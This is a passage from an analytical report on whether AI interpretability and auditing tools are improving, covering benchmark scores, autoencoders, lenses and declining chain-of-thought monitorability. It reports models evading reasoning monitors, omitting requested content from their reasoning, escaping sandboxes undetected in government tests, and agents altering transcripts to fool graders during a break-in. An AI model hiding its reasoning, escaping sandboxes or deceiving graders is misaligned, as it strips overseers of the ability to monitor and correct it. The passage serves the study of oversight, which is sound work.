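| July 2025 | Same agent, many runs pooled | Same | Same | 42% |
| December 2025 | Activation oracles | Their developers tested them on other models | None | No score |
| May 2026 | Newer agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | No training data; natural-language autoencoder trained on generic text | Revised grader | 12–15% |
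| May 2026 | Same newer agent | No training data; other tools | Revised grader | Under 3% |

The trend in scores doesn't measure progress in the tools, because almost everything except the target changed between the dates. The agents' single-run scores are flat at about 13%, while a trend that starts from the human teams' results falls steeply.

The agents of 2026 had no help from the training data, so their task was much harder. But they also ran on a newer model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded them in a way that gave more credit to evidence from the target's internals. If these effects simply add up, the change in the score $S$ is

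$$S_{2026} - S_{2025} = \Delta_{\text{tool}} + \Delta_{\text{investigator}} + \Delta_{\text{access}} + \Delta_{\text{grading}}$$

The left side is close to zero. The tool might have helped a lot, with the loss of the training data cancelling the gain, or it might have helped little, with the newer investigator offsetting that loss. One equation cannot determine four unknowns, and the effects may not be additive, since a tool may help a strong investigator more than a weak one.

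Researchers could separate the effects by testing the old and new investigators with both the old and new tools, using the same grader. Suppose the old investigator scored 13% with the old tool and 20% with the new one, and the new investigator scored 30% and 38%. The new tool would add 7 or 8 percentage points, and the new investigator would add 17 or 18. Nobody has published such a comparison for this model.

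These changes make it impossible to estimate a slope from the results. The comparison within May 2026 is still valid, and in it the same investigator did at least 9 points better with the natural-language autoencoder than without it. This measures uplift at only one date and on one planted flaw, and a trend would need at least one more such measurement.

A second measurement will be harder to get as investigators improve. Sonnet 4.6 had no knowledge of the published game, but a later model may have been trained on the papers about it and could name the hidden aim from memory, with or without a tool.

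### Scores that rose without predicting much

Some scores for single tools have improved steadily, but the history of sparse autoencoders gives reason for caution about extrapolating such trends. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) looks back on the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. The team tracked how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and new designs improved that accuracy.

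Nobody could tell from the improvement in reconstruction what autoencoders were good for. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent news but was never realistic, and the team could not tell how small an error was small enough. The team had hoped to learn whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable, but by its own account it learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that had drawn it to the method.

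The team learned more from tasks with a practical result, such as its comparison with linear probes. That comparison contradicted the team's prediction that interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues now recommend "proxy tasks", objective tests that researchers choose because success on them, unlike a falling reconstruction error, would convince them they were closer to their real goal.

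Natural-language autoencoders have improved even more smoothly at reconstruction, and a forecaster could extrapolate that trend with some confidence. But better reconstruction has not made their descriptions more accurate.

Activation oracles come closer to showing real progress. Their AObench score rose on the same target model, and the test involved no agent whose improvement could explain the gain. But the score measures answers to individual questions about a small model, not performance in audits.

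Lenses have changed fastest. The Jacobian lens, the R-lens and the J++ lens all appeared within a few months in 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code and fitted lenses for J++, so other researchers could add it to AuditBench and test whether the improvement helps investigators. Until someone does, the progress in lenses is not evidence that audits are improving.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

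The models have changed as well as the tools. Many now write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Auditors read this text, and developers run automated monitors on it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

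At the end of 2025, chain-of-thought monitoring seemed to work fairly well. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper first posted that December, found frontier models generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, though it warned that this might not last.

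GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse. Its chain of thought contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post about the model's system card, describes the tests. OpenAI gave one monitor only the model's inputs and chain of thought, and measured how much of the model's misbehaviour it caught. OpenAI ran the tests under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which the model had a reason to evade the monitor.

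OpenAI cautions in its safety overview that the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so. The company found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack, AISI reviewed Astra independently and agreed that its reasoning was more opaque than its predecessors'.

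The finding started a public argument. TNW (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who called it extremely concerning that Astra seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

AISI published measurements on several companies' models in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take the student more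 than about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no data on how often models do this unasked in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so the undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all runs:

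$$(1 - 0.64) \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model from a developer AISI has not named escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, worse than the older models but better than Mythos 5.2. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The direction of change is fairly clear, but three results like these don't form a smooth curve.

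Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change in Anthropic's models in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The findings come from two developers and a government institute, so they are unlikely to be due to one company's training method or one flawed test.

### A forecast that failed within months

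The same ability provides a rare test of extrapolation in this area. The Think Fast project measured the time horizon of models that answer without a chain of thought, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully in half of attempts. Its median prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

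In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers ran Astra on their tasks and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to measure its limit. But even the bottom of the range is above the level predicted for 2028, and the 15-to-40-minute range includes the level predicted for 2030.

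This forecast had far better data than anyone has for audits. It used one measure across seven years of models, and no investigator or change of access affected the results. Even so, a single new model, Astra, exceeded the forecast within months. Astra did especially well on tasks that require several steps in sequence, which suggests it had a kind of ability that earlier models mostly lacked. An audit forecast would also depend on such abilities, because they determine how much a target model reveals in text.

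### What the decline means for white-box tools

A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything must still compute the intermediate results, which must leave some trace in its activations. An auditor who can read only text will miss them. The case for trying to read a model's internals is therefore stronger when the model writes less, and Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring more urgently.

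None of this is evidence that the tools can audit large models. The usual tests of a lens involve only one unstated reasoning step. A hard competition problem may involve dozens of interdependent steps, and a list of ten words per token would record them poorly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The decline could also make white-box tools harder to build and check. The improved activation oracles were trained on questions based on the target model's written reasoning, and a target that writes less would provide less of it. Researchers also compare a tool's output with the model's written statements, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for test awareness, and they have less to compare when the model writes little.

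If models become harder to monitor, the uplift from an interpretability tool could rise even though the tool hasn't improved. Suppose that auditors using only chat find 50% of the flaws in today's models, and that a white-box tool raises this to 55%. In the next generation, chat finds only 30%, and the same tool raises it to 45%. The tool's uplift has tripled from 5 percentage points to 15, but auditors who use it now miss 55% of flaws, up from 45%. A forecaster would therefore need to track the overall rate at which auditors find flaws as well as the uplift.

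*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for reading models' internals. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had successfully made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, because the agents believed a grader would read them. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none.

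The case for monitoring written reasoning is stronger than this suggests. Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry also cites the DeepMind team's judgement that most interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models that act over many steps in complicated environments. That description fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face but not the yardstick model, which puts chocolate in recipes.

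Future models could differ more from the ones tested. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors back to itself instead of words. They also disagreed about how much models will use concepts that people don't have. Natural-language autoencoders and lenses translate activations into human vocabulary, so either change could make these methods less informative.

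### Anthropic's goals for interpretability

The best-known forecast from people working on interpretability is nearly due. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Current results fall well short of that. White-box tools helped only modestly even on the easiest AuditBench models and not at all in CHIVE, and Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 missed how severe the model's misalignment was. Nobody can currently tell whether any method detects "most" problems in a commercial model either, because no full list of its problems exists.

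Anthropic has since published goals that are easier to check. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned safety work with target dates, and its *Previous goals* page lists goals it has completed or dropped. In February 2026 the company committed to using interpretability in its alignment assessments to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October 2026. This is a much lower bar than detecting most problems. Anthropic had high confidence in meeting the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability, but only moderate confidence in meeting the parts that did. It warned that there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release.

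On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported in its update that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. The company had also tested its alignment arguments with deliberately flawed models, though less extensively than it intended. Anthropic didn't state in the update whether interpretability added anything that behavioural methods would have missed, which was the test it had set.

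Anthropic explains that it wants time to consider which alignment goals are most effective, and promises to publish more about its thinking, so the retirement is not an admission of failure. The current roadmap has dated goals for security, misuse investigations, internal monitoring and policy, but none for interpretability. The dated goals include a proposal on access for independent evaluators, due on 15 December 2026. The roadmap does list systematic alignment audits among the activities Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which the company considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

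Evan Hubinger's remark that alignment auditing is getting harder, which Axios reported around the release of Astra, is consistent with this. If auditors need new techniques just to keep up, the existing ones probably work less often on new models. Hubinger gave no figures, but he works on such audits and can see results that outsiders cannot.

### Two laboratories change direction

Past progress is also a poorer guide because research goals have changed. For years, the field's main ambition was to reverse-engineer networks by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out reverse-engineering succeeding with more time and investment, but they consider near-complete understanding still far off.

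Their main example of the alternative is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against awareness of tests raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. A steering vector is crude and explains very little about a network, but here it corrected a measurement that had stopped working. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) points out that simple steering had done better than more complex methods.

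*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing something new only after the simple methods have failed. It calls this "method minimalism". A comparison with these simple methods is also what audits of interpretability tools have most often lacked.

Nanda's personal view had already changed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, commenting on the DeepMind post, called this outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few leading researchers.

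Other critics think the team is giving up too much. One commenter argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries from their expected use. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially if they had pursued only ideas that would be useful within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that safety researchers can reduce risk substantially without a complete theory of intelligence. The disagreement matters for forecasting because incremental work might produce a trend that someone could extrapolate, whereas a scientific breakthrough would not show up in the earlier data.

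Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a model describing another model's activations can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. Researchers could then improve their score on a practical task without understanding the target model any better. Yogesh wants them to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". In the Qwen experiment, almost entirely false descriptions gave good reconstructions, so the worry is justified for at least one metric, reconstruction error. DeepMind's team prefers tasks with known answers to that metric because it is harder to do well on them with invented descriptions.

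Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully. It now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey points to the demand for investigations after incidents such as the attacks by Claude models. Such investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted.

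Counted from the date of the update, that range is about June 2027 to June 2028. Both teams now aim for partial, useful results, and neither has published a target for how often its methods should catch a flaw. A forecaster can tell from these plans what the laboratories will work on, but not how well the work will turn out.

### What could speed things up

Future results could be better than the recent record suggests, for two reasons. First, Cammarata may be right that researchers were wrong to think individual neurons too tangled to interpret. If most neurons in large language models are interpretable, auditors could avoid the expense of training an autoencoder for every new model. They would also lose less information, because they would be reading the network's own neurons instead of a reconstruction.

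The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the idea while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Other researchers have responded with both praise and scepticism. The most striking evidence comes from the last layer of an image classifier, which is very different from a language model that acts over thousands of steps. Readable neurons would also not close the tool-to-agent gap.

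The other hope is that AI agents will do much of the research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable.

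In those tasks, Claude could use benchmarks to check whether a change had worked. Auditing has few trustworthy benchmarks, and an agent that optimised for AuditBench might produce a tool that works only on planted flaws. In *Pando* and CHIVE, agents that tried to get more out of existing tools gained little or nothing, though such brief attempts are weak evidence about what agents could achieve by inventing new tools.

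Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is pursuing a related plan by training what it calls oversight foundation models, AI models that specialise in testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. In November 2026 it published work on scaling laws for predicting the effects of further training. A scaling law relates performance to the amount of data or computation. If one held for auditing, forecasters could extrapolate from it more reliably than from a handful of scores from different dates.

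AI agents already do some auditing work, with mixed results. METR's investigators had so much evidence from the Hugging Face break-in that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", Axios reports. More capable agents should make fewer mistakes, but they would also speed up the development of new models, so auditors could fall further behind even with better tools.
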